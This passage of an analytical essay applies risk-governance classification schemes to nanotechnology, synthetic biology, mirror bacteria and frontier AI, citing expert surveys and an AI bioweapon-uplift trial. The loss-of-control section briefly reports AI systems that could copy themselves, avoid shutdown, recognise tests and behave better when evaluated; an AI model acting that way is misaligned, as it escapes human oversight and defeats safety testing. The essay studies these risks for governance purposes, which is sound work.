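*Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* mentions "No Nano" graffiti in Grenoble, a French centre of research, and a study that linked the deaths of two Chinese factory workers to nanoparticles. The French government held a national public debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, but protesters disrupted so many meetings that the organisers had to cancel some.

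But nanotechnology did not provoke a dispute on the scale of the one over GM. *What is the problem?* (Boholm and Larsson, 2019) reviewed 62 papers on communicating nanotechnology to the public and found that only a minority of people took an active interest. Many knew little about it, and surveys generally found people more enthusiastic about its benefits than worried about its risks, though they were warier of its use in food and cosmetics. The people Aitken and colleagues consulted said that policymakers found it hard to interest citizens in the subject at all.

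This calm doesn't mean that people trust the products. *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest* cites a 2020 study for the EU's chemicals agency in which 62% of people considered products less safe once they knew the products contained nanomaterials. The people Aitken and colleagues consulted knew of no major incidents in recent years, but said that more than a decade of research had produced no clear consensus on the risks.

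One explanation is that early engagement worked. Dudley (2023), in *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, argues that nanotechnology avoided stumbling because a wide range of people helped guide its development, and recommends the same for AI. The American government's nanotechnology programme expected social scientists to help forestall public resistance, according to *The larger world of nano* in Physics Today.

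The public barely noticed nanotechnology, so workshops on it can't have changed public opinion much. If engagement helped, it probably did so indirectly, by making companies and regulators more careful. Some evidence suggests that companies were careful, but for mixed reasons. *Nanopesticides and Nanofertilizers* reports that pesticide makers feared a repeat of the GM dispute and seemed to lose interest in nanotechnology. But they may have lost interest mainly because the small particles did little for the problems their researchers wanted to solve.

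The products may also explain the calm. Shoppers had been unable to avoid GM soya, and a few large companies made most of the profit. Nanotechnology was spread over sun creams, paints and computer chips, so there was no single product or company to boycott. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which carry their genetic material in tiny fat particles, closely resemble the targeted drugs on Roco and Renn's list. They caused a bitter dispute, but it was mostly about vaccine safety and compulsion. In this case, Roco and Renn were right to suggest in 2006 that controversy would attach to particular uses.

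### Synthetic biology and the case against early restriction

The IRGC thought poor regulation of synthetic biology could hold back a useful technology. Its *Concept note* (2009) warned that an uncertain policy environment might hamper commercial development. The ETC Group, a campaign group that opposes many new biotechnologies, told delegates to a UN biodiversity conference in 2010 that the effects on wild species were unknown "but could be devastating". It also expected companies to use the technology to gain patent monopolies.

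The IRGC treated the risks of synthetic biology as mainly uncertain, but opposed restricting the field for that reason alone. The classification is reasonable for organisms with no close natural relative, because biologists can't use a relative's behaviour to predict what such organisms would do outside a laboratory. IRGC's *Risk Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2010) lists several issues left open at the workshop behind its guidelines, including whether regulators should treat the field as a technology or as a science.

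Governments mostly followed the moderate course. The UN biodiversity conference urged countries to be cautious about releasing synthetic life into the environment, but did not ban it. In voluntary guidance issued the same year, the US government asked companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they requested. *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks* (Oye, 2012), a paper for the IRGC, used DNA synthesis as a case for rules that agencies revise as they learn. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive concluded that the existing rules for GM organisms were adequate for the near future.

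The field has since grown without a public dispute like the one over GM crops. HSE's review found that people in public debates were more positive about synthetic biology than about other genetic modification. It suggested this was because researchers shared more information and the benefits seemed to go to society rather than to companies. This explanation is plausible, but people who agree to spend a day discussing synthetic biology may not be typical of the public.

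### Mirror life

A more serious dispute, over mirror bacteria, began inside the field. Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and the US Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that it isn't possible with current technology.

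In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against ever trying to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They forecast that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and reversed molecules might not fit. The viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might fail to control mirror bacteria for the same reason.

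The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might not starve, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it, because some nutrients have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that the lack of predators might make up for the scarcity of food, and that someone could engineer the bacteria to digest ordinary nutrients.

By the IRGC's definitions, mirror life is an uncertain risk, like synthetic biology as a whole. But regulators can't manage it with the usual small, reversible steps. If the warning is right, nobody could recover even a few mirror bacteria after releasing them, and even a laboratory trial would depend on containment never failing. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not fund attempts to build them.

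Few scientists have defended building mirror bacteria. John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a fully synthetic genome in 2010, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

The main disagreement is over how much of the research leading towards mirror cells should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, has argued against halting work on such molecules. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Biologists who agree on all of this can still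 disagree about whether the drugs are worth the extra danger, so this part of the dispute is about values as well as evidence.

The warning has already changed what scientists do. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some scientists who signed the warning had once worked towards mirror life themselves. They now believe nobody is actively pursuing mirror bacteria, The Biologist reports.

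Formal decisions have been slower. Scientists have met in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere, and the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the scientists who issued the warning also organise meetings. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium, but its advice is not binding. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the American research institute RAND, argues that prevention will last only if the United States works with China. No international treaty specifically forbids making mirror life. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) confirms that it was still hypothetical in November 2026.

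### Classing a technology early

These cases suggest that putting a whole technology in one risk class is of limited use. "Uncertain" covered both a modified yeast that makes a drug in a steel tank and a bacterium that might spread around the world. The IRGC's advice against broad restriction was sensible for the yeast, and the 2024 advice not to build was sensible for the bacterium. The two organisms differ in whether anyone could undo a mistake, which is one of the WBGU's criteria but doesn't determine the IRGC class.

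Roco and Renn divided nanotechnology by generation, so they had to predict products that didn't exist yet. They expected artificial organs built from the nanoscale up to appear from 2010, but none are on sale yet. A public debate about these organs in 2006 would have been largely speculative. Their classification of passive structures was more useful, though partly wrong, because it led them to recommend that researchers develop tests that regulators later needed.

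It is much harder to judge whether early engagement prevented a backlash, because none would occur if the forecast of public anger was wrong or if people acted on it in time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar technologies or countries with and without early engagement. But governments tend to hold debates where they already expect trouble, which can make engagement look useless or even harmful, as it might in France. Large technological controversies are also rare, so there are few cases to compare.

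Mirror life will be even harder to assess. If nobody builds it, the warning may have prevented a catastrophe, or the bacteria might have been harmless. The only direct test would be the experiment that the 38 scientists want to prevent.

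## Can a risk be classed before the dispute is settled?

Roco and Renn had trouble classing products that nobody had made yet. A deeper objection is that if people disagree about what is known, even about a hazard that scientists have studied for decades, an official who chooses a governance class may have to take a side before the discussion has begun.

### An argument in five steps

1. The class of a risk determines who takes part in judging it and which methods they use.
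2. The right class depends on how much people know about the risk, and on whether they disagree about facts or values.
3. In a serious dispute, the parties disagree about exactly these things.
4. Whoever chooses the class must therefore accept one party's account of the dispute.
5. So one party's account determines who takes part and how, before anyone has properly heard the other side.

Suppose a manufacturer says its product is well tested, and a campaign group says nobody has looked for the right effects. If officials class the risk as complex, specialists will review the existing tests. If they class it as uncertain, the manufacturer will have to start with small, reversible steps. Either way, officials will have decided an important point against one side without hearing its case.

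Renn writes that his system depends on classing risks at the beginning and then using a different procedure for each class. He also says that complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity describe the state of people's knowledge about a hazard rather than the hazard itself, so an official can't find the class just by inspecting a chemical or a crop.

Renn makes classing a risk harder by asking officials to do it before the assessment starts, even though his definition of ambiguity presupposes accepted assessment results. In 2017 IRGC moved this step to after the appraisal so that officials could use what the assessors had learned, but the class then comes too late to influence who does the appraisal or how. If the assessors never looked for the effects that worry the campaign group, their results may make the risk seem better understood than it is.

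The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the parties disagree about what determines the class. The German council's members disagreed about the risk from modified plants but could still place it under Pythia, a type for unknown risks. The objection therefore applies only to disputes about how much is known or about what kind of disagreement the parties are having.

### Changing labels

Two of the German council's six types depend on which side of a dispute is right. Electromagnetic fields are a Medusa risk only if the experts who see little danger are right, and gradual climate change is a Cassandra risk only if the people warning about it are. In both cases the council sided with most of the experts, which is reasonable when experts largely agree. But some of the experts on mobile phone radiation were giving warnings, and the choice of type affects what an official does, which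 is to calm the public about a Medusa risk or alarm it about a Cassandra risk.

Renn used electromagnetic fields in 2005 to illustrate interpretative ambiguity. But van Asselt and van Bree (2011), in *Uncertainty, precaution and risk governance*, describe a paper by van Dijk and colleagues that treats them as uncertain because at least some relevant scientists and stakeholders see them that way. This rule avoids having to decide who is right, but it favours the doubters, because a manufacturer could never get its product out of the uncertain class while one relevant scientist still objected.

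Gene technology has also had several labels.

| Source | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|
| WBGU, 1998 | Release of certain modified plants | Pythia |
| Renn, 2005 | Long-term effects of modified species in nature | Uncertainty |
| Renn, 2005 | Modified food | Normative ambiguity |
| Renn, 2005 | Modified organisms in farming | Ambiguity |
| IRGC, 2017 | New organisms released before a full assessment | Uncertainty |
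| IRGC, 2017 | Modified crops | Ambiguity |

Part of this inconsistency is only apparent. Klinke and Renn's later grouping puts the Pythia class among the uncertain risks, and people can be ignorant about a plant's effects in the wild while disagreeing about whether anyone needs it as food. But a field of modified maize is both a crop and a release into the environment, and the two labels lead to different discussions. In the forum for uncertain risks, participants look for a balance between too much protection and too little. Renn says this can't address the public's concerns about modified crops, which include industrial farming, tampering with nature and whether rich countries need such food. An official who classed the maize as an uncertain risk would therefore leave out the questions Renn considers central.

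Splitting climate change into separate risks is harder to defend. The council divided it among the Cassandra, Cyclops and Pythia classes, for which Klinke and Renn's later scheme prescribes public discussion, expert analysis and precaution respectively. But a government can reduce all three risks by cutting emissions. Even if each risk is in the right class, the government has to make one decision about how much to cut, and the scheme gives it three different ways to decide.

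### The academic critics

The Dutch government had asked several advisory bodies how to deal with new and uncertain risks, and in 2009 some of them held a conference on the subject in Scheveningen. The papers appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2011. In their introduction, van Asselt and van Bree observe that the contributors question, openly or by implication, whether governance should start by classifying risks at all. They call this a step "backwards" from the leading approach of the preceding years.

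De Vries, Verhoeven and Boeckhout (2011) make the most direct criticism in *Taming uncertainty*. They argue that classifications are unreliable guides for policymakers because risks move between categories, and the same risk can belong in different categories for different people. They attribute these problems to a misunderstanding of how risk and uncertainty are related. In their view, people make a risk calculable through a great deal of research, which sometimes fails. They therefore want policy to start from uncertainty and treat calculable risk as one possible result.

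This approach comes from the WRR, a think tank that advises the Dutch government. Its report *Uncertain safety* (2008) recommended writing a new version of the precautionary principle into the constitution, one that would extend people's responsibilities beyond the harm they can foresee. A company that had made no effort to find out about a danger could not defend itself by saying that nobody had known about it.

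Van Asselt and Renn (2011), in *Risk governance*, proposed principles instead of classes. Under these principles, the people who deal with a risk should communicate with those concerned and include them, integrate different kinds of knowledge and values, and keep reflecting on what they are doing. The principles apply throughout the process, so nobody has to choose a class first. But they are much less specific than the escalator. An official who accepts the principle of inclusion, for example, still has to decide whether to invite toxicologists or residents, and how many.

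Other critics think that such general models overlook how organisations work. Boholm, Corvellec and Karlsson (2012), in *The practice of risk governance*, studied public transport management, river management and railway planning. They found that people dealt with risks in their daily work, relying on routines, trust and mutual understanding to solve practical problems within the rules. They therefore recommend starting from each organisation's context and practice rather than from a formal framework such as the IRGC's. This is good advice for a railway, where engineers and planners have worked together for years, but it is less useful for a new technology, where the people involved may have no shared routines and little trust in each other.

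Some critics wanted to keep the framework. Ragnar Löfstedt and van Asselt reviewed it in 2008 and said, among other criticisms, that it needed to be simplified further. Renn has also continued to revise it. In *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* (2020), Aven and Renn still counted how best to characterise risks among the unresolved issues, and suggested a modified classification.

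Dropping the classes would not remove the circularity, because any authority has to choose a procedure before the dispute is over, and even a uniform procedure favors one side. If experts judge every risk, people who think the dispute is about values are at a disadvantage. If every risk starts as uncertain, as de Vries and colleagues prefer, a company that has already done the research must argue that its risk is not uncertain. The classes at least require officials to state what kind of dispute they think they are dealing with, so that others can challenge that judgment.

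### Four ways to keep the classes

Renn proposes that a screening board choose the class. Assessors, risk managers and key stakeholders, such as companies, campaign groups and other agencies, would sit on the board, which would also set priorities and plan who takes part later. This is fairer than leaving the choice to one official, because a manufacturer and a campaign group can each challenge the other's description of the dispute before the board chooses a class.

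But the board has almost the same membership as the forum for uncertain risks. Members of the public join only if the board classes a risk as ambiguous, so they are absent when it makes that decision. Companies and campaign groups may also prefer negotiating with each other to a citizen jury that neither can control. Adding a few randomly chosen residents to the board would help, and would cost little because it meets only briefly.

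Renn accepts that the parties may not agree on a class. If they don't, the only possible compromise may be to examine the worst case and ask how well people could monitor the risk, detect harm in time and remove the source. These are largely the tools of the precaution-based strategy. A deadlock therefore puts the risk close to the uncertain class, so a party that wants this result can get it by continuing to disagree.

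Another answer is to make every class provisional. Renn expects officials to change a risk's class as they collect data. A judge faces a similar problem when she must decide, before hearing a case, whether she has the authority to hear it. She decides on limited evidence, but a mistake does little lasting harm if a higher court corrects it soon enough.

However, a risk's class also affects what people find out about it. An agency that classes a risk as simple will follow its routine and pay for little research, so the evidence that would change its mind may never appear. Van Asselt and Renn concluded from the literature that authorities consistently treat complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks as if they were simple. Provisional classes therefore need a fixed review date, and outsiders need a way to demand an earlier review.

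Revising a risk's class can also harm people who relied on the earlier one. A company may have built a factory on the assumption that its product posed a routine risk. Jaap Spier, a Dutch lawyer who contributed to the 2011 papers, considered the line between known and potential risks fluid and doubted that the difference should be legally decisive. If courts agreed with him, reclassification would affect the company's liability less, though it could still change which tests and permits the company needed.

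Officials could also score complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity separately instead of choosing one class. If a product scored high on uncertainty and medium on ambiguity, the agency would combine a small trial with a modest public discussion. The manufacturer and the campaign group would not have to argue over which class applies.

The parties would still argue over the scores, and someone would have to decide how high a score justifies a citizen jury. Scores could also become inflated, because the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to give a disputed product a high score on everything. That would call for every procedure at once, so the escalator would no longer save time.

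The most promising answer is to class the questions within a risk rather than the risk as a whole. For modified maize, scientists can estimate how far the pollen travels, officials can plan for effects on wild plants that nobody has studied, and citizens can discuss whether they want industrial farming. Most of the labels in the table then make sense, because each refers to a different question. People are also more likely to agree on how to class a narrow question. A seed company and an organic farmer may disagree about the other questions but accept that measurements can show how far pollen travels.

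Someone still has to write the list of questions. If the seed company writes it, the list may not include whether the country needs the crop. The answers also have to be combined into one decision, as with cuts in emissions, and Britain's three reviews of genetically modified crops showed that ministers had little guidance for doing this. Classing by question therefore doesn't remove the circularity, but it makes each early choice smaller and easier to correct. An official who forgets a question can add it later without restarting the process.

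### One additive, two mistakes

The harm done by choosing the wrong class depends on which mistake officials make. Suppose a town of 100,000 people is considering a tap water additive that would prevent 3,000 cavities a year.

In one version of the case, the additive is new. Everyone in the town would welcome it if it were safe, but nobody knows what it does to the kidneys over several years, so the risk is uncertain. The council notices that people are arguing, wrongly classes the risk as ambiguous and convenes a citizen panel. The members find that they all want healthy teeth and healthy kidneys, and they recommend the additive. The council then supplies it to the whole town. If it damages the kidneys of one person in 100 within five years, 1,000 people will be ill, compared with 20 if the council had first run a trial in a district of 2,000.

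A public debate can also make a factual dispute worse. In another of the 2011 papers, Löfstedt and colleagues described three cases in which public attention greatly amplified uncertain risks. The consequences included harm to patient safety, needless restrictions on products and a switch to more dangerous substitutes. They wanted regulators to target public deliberation better rather than abandon it, and scientists to review the risk assessments behind policy. The town's citizen panel might just as easily have frightened people away from a harmless additive.

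In the other version, doctors have studied the additive for decades and agree that it is safe. Some residents object because they don't think a council should medicate people through their taps. The risk is ambiguous, but the council wrongly classes it as uncertain and orders a five-year trial in the same district. The trial confirms that the additive is safe, which everyone already knew. Meanwhile, the rest of the town goes without it and has 14,700 cavities that the additive could have prevented (98% of 15,000).

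The objectors are no happier, since the council has medicated 2,000 people without their consent to answer a question nobody had asked. They also learn that the council listens only to arguments about safety. Some may start claiming that the additive is dangerous, much as European governments claimed that modified crops were dangerous when they wanted to ban them for other reasons. The council may then find it harder to tell what people actually object to.

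If the council doesn't know which version it is dealing with, it might look for a default class. Suppose that the citizen panel would approve the additive, and that a trial would reveal any damage. The trial costs 14,700 cavities and, if the additive is harmful, saves 980 people from kidney damage. If *q* is the chance that the additive is harmful and *k* is the number of cavities that would be as bad as one case of kidney damage, the trial is worthwhile when

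*q* × 980 × *k* > 14,700, or *q* × *k* > 15

Someone who sets *k* at 60 will want the trial if the chance of harm is above 25%, while someone who sets it at 1,500 will want it if the chance is above 1%. Kidney damage is permanent and much worse than a cavity, so the calculation often favours treating the risk as uncertain. But *k* is a value judgement, and the council can't calculate *q*, because a risk is uncertain when the knowledge needed to do so is missing. A default class would therefore decide both for everyone in advance. The formula also leaves out residents who object to compulsion and would reject the additive however many cavities it prevented.

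The case for a cautious default is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, a small trial can reveal it and waiting costs little.

The town could avoid much of the problem by giving the additive to 2,000 volunteers while a citizen panel discusses whether the council should ever put it in everyone's water. Nobody would take it against their will, and the council would learn about its effects on kidneys and the panel's views on consent before it had to decide. This works because the additive is not yet in use and the council can stop supplying it. It would not work for mirror bacteria, which might be impossible to contain once released, and it would have come too late for mobile phones in 2000, when they were already widely used.

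## Which class frontier AI risks fall into

Like mobile phones, frontier AI came into wide use before scientists agreed how dangerous it was, but expert opinion varies much more widely on AI. Some experts think there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, while others put the chance above 1 in 2.

### How far experts disagree

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the most recent figures. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Participants gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses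 the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about speed, which is also hard to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the previous survey, in which experts predicted the longest software task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4. By the time it closed three weeks later, the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for one model.

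Medians also don't show how far apart individual forecasts are. In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Leaving out the seven who answered zero, the lowest 5% put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at no more than about one in a million, and the highest 5% put it at 37% or more. A regulator can't use track records to choose between superforecasters and subject experts, because the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

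Specialists in AI risk tend to give higher figures. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part in a Delphi survey of 24 AI risks. They rated only the risks they knew about, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers twice. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. But "catastrophic" included anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such surveys. After three rounds, the specialists still disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

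An older survey, from 2023, had 2,778 AI researchers as respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. At the Harvard event studied in the 2026 paper, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

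### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023 the institute tested whether a long debate could narrow the gap, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 subject experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group began with a median of 25% and the sceptics with 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

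Even this small change was not all due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other. Their disagreement also wasn't mainly about the next few years. They looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

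Much of the dispute came from more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as causing a large fall in population or well-being.

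The exercise resembled the group Delphi that Renn recommends for complex risks. By his rule, a range of estimates as wide as 0.12% to 20% makes the risk uncertain. The two groups disagreed less about values. Many sceptics found their own low estimates worrying, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. However, the institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so their reluctance to change their minds may not be typical of experts.

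### How the parties describe the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable". Risks that pose this dilemma are uncertain in the IRGC's terms.

In 2023 Bengio said there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists researchers with estimates above 80%, but warns that many such figures have no time limit and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent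 loss of power or some other catastrophe.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took another position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also call society's resilience, which Renn recommends for uncertain risks, the most neglected defence.

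*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether experts should express the danger as a single probability, because with AI "ignorance is the dominant form of uncertainty, not randomness". It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker learns more from both figures than from a single number in between. Experts could likewise give a lower and an upper bound for the danger from AI.

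The people who developed the risk governance frameworks have said little about frontier AI. The IRGC published work on decision-making algorithms and deepfakes in 2018 and 2019, but its centre closed in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Most researchers who study AI risk management start from other frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO 31000, an international standard. It sorts problems by whether experts lack a consensus, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone recommends. To keep the task manageable, it leaves out communication and consultation, which are central to the IRGC's approach.

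The closest recent equivalent is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly, and tests before release where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. These distinctions are similar to the WBGU's criteria of delay, ubiquity and reversibility, and don't depend on how far people disagree.

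### Help with biological weapons

The WBGU's decision tree starts with whether there is good reason to suspect harm, whether the possible damage is known, and whether its probability can be roughly estimated. Experts largely agree that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Experts disagree about how much practical obstacles still protect the public, and therefore about how much AI raises the probability of an attack.

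On the second question, frontier AI risks fall outside the normal area because the possible damage is too great. On the third, the best match is Cyclops, the type for high damage with an unknown probability. The probability depends partly on what people do, as in the council's example of AIDS.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured one part of that probability in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The novices attempted five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy that isn't known to cause disease. One group could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally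 block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices could complete such a task without AI, about 140 could with it, though the data are compatible with any number from 74 to 262. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

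People can accept these figures and still draw different conclusions. One reader may be reassured that the main result showed no benefit and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. Another may worry about the extra progress and the possible 2.6-fold increase, since a terrorist group could work for longer than eight weeks. A third may think the trial shows little about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger and may not give novices wrong DNA sequences as often as the tested models did.

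Only some of this is interpretative ambiguity in Renn's sense. Whether newer models help novices more is a factual question that another trial could answer, although developers might release stronger models before it finished. The question of what counts as harm is closer to Renn's brain study example. Specialists could agree that AI gets novices through more steps without helping more of them finish, and still disagree about whether this is dangerous in itself. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. Researchers could test this too, but a regulator would have to choose a measure of danger before the results came in.

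In the IRGC's scheme, the laboratory question is complex and suited to specialists. The chance that someone will attempt an attack is uncertain because no trial can measure it.

### AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattack passes the first question easily because AI-assisted attacks are already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that criminals and attackers linked to governments use general-purpose AI in their operations. The FBI also records losses from cyber-enabled crime, and reported nearly $21 billion for 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects reported losses in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

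These records don't show how much of the increase AI caused, because criminals may also have found more victims online or more victims may have reported their losses. Experts also don't know whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker could exploit such flaws, but the software's owner could use the same agent to find and repair them first. The risk is mainly complex because it has so many interacting causes, and security specialists can study it through incident reports and tests.

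The WBGU's types fit cyberattacks less well. A single stolen payment is a local, reversible loss that might belong in the normal area, but millions of thefts add up to serious damage. None of the six types combines a high probability with damage that appears at once, because the council assumed that regulators would already have acted on such a risk. An attack that cut off a continent's electricity would be easier to place. It would be a Cyclops risk, because engineers could estimate the worst damage but not the probability.

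### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree even on the first question, whether there is good reason to suspect harm. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report finds that expert views on the probability vary widely. In February 2026 the report concluded that current systems weren't capable enough to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models were also recognising tests and finding loopholes in them more often.

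Loss of control looks like a Cassandra risk to people who share Bengio's view, because a 20% chance of catastrophe is high and they think governments are ignoring their warnings. But Cassandra risks also involve a long delay between cause and damage, which fits an AI system that behaves well for years before doing harm but not one that escapes control soon after its release.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over. For people who agree with him, loss of control is a Medusa risk, because the main problem is the public's fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives this view little support. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Such an event could be much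 smaller than a loss of control, but the estimates don't suggest that the public is more frightened than the experts.

People who think nobody can estimate the danger of frontier AI would call it a Pythia risk. The World Internet Conference comes close to this view when it describes catastrophic AI risks as "insufficiently understood in terms of the conditions that could trigger them". Frontier AI could also belong in the Pandora class, which covers damage that spreads everywhere and lasts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developers can't recall it, and an AI that copied itself onto computers around the world would be even harder to remove.

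These types lead to some odd choices of strategy. Klinke and Renn's later scheme prescribes public discussion for both Cassandra and Medusa risks. LeCun's and Bengio's views would therefore lead to the same strategy, even though LeCun would want officials to calm the public and Bengio would want them to alarm it. The scheme prescribes containment and small steps for Pythia and Pandora risks, whose probability is uncertain. Yet someone who believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe has at least as much reason to want containment as someone who has no idea how likely it is.

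A regulator may not have to settle this dispute before acting. If she decides that there isn't even a well-founded suspicion, she would still take much the same precautions under the council's branch for unknown risks as she would for the Pythia type. She would do much less only if she classified the risk as the Medusa type. But small, careful trials will be less useful than they were for pesticides if a model can detect a trial and behaves better during one.

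Loss of control is mainly an uncertain risk in the IRGC's scheme. The 2017 text defines ambiguity broadly enough that experts' disagreement about the probability of loss of control also makes it an ambiguous risk, which would call for involving the wider public.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason to suspect harm? | Mostly agreed | Agreed | Disputed |
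| Outside the normal area? | Agreed | Agreed for major attacks, debatable for petty fraud | Agreed, except by those who put the chance near zero |
| WBGU type | Cyclops | Cyclops for major attacks, none for frequent crime | Cassandra, Medusa, Pythia or Pandora |
| Main IRGC class | Uncertain | Complex | Uncertain |
| Main factual dispute | How much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills | Whether attackers or defenders gain more | Whether it can happen at all, and how soon |

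### Disputes about values

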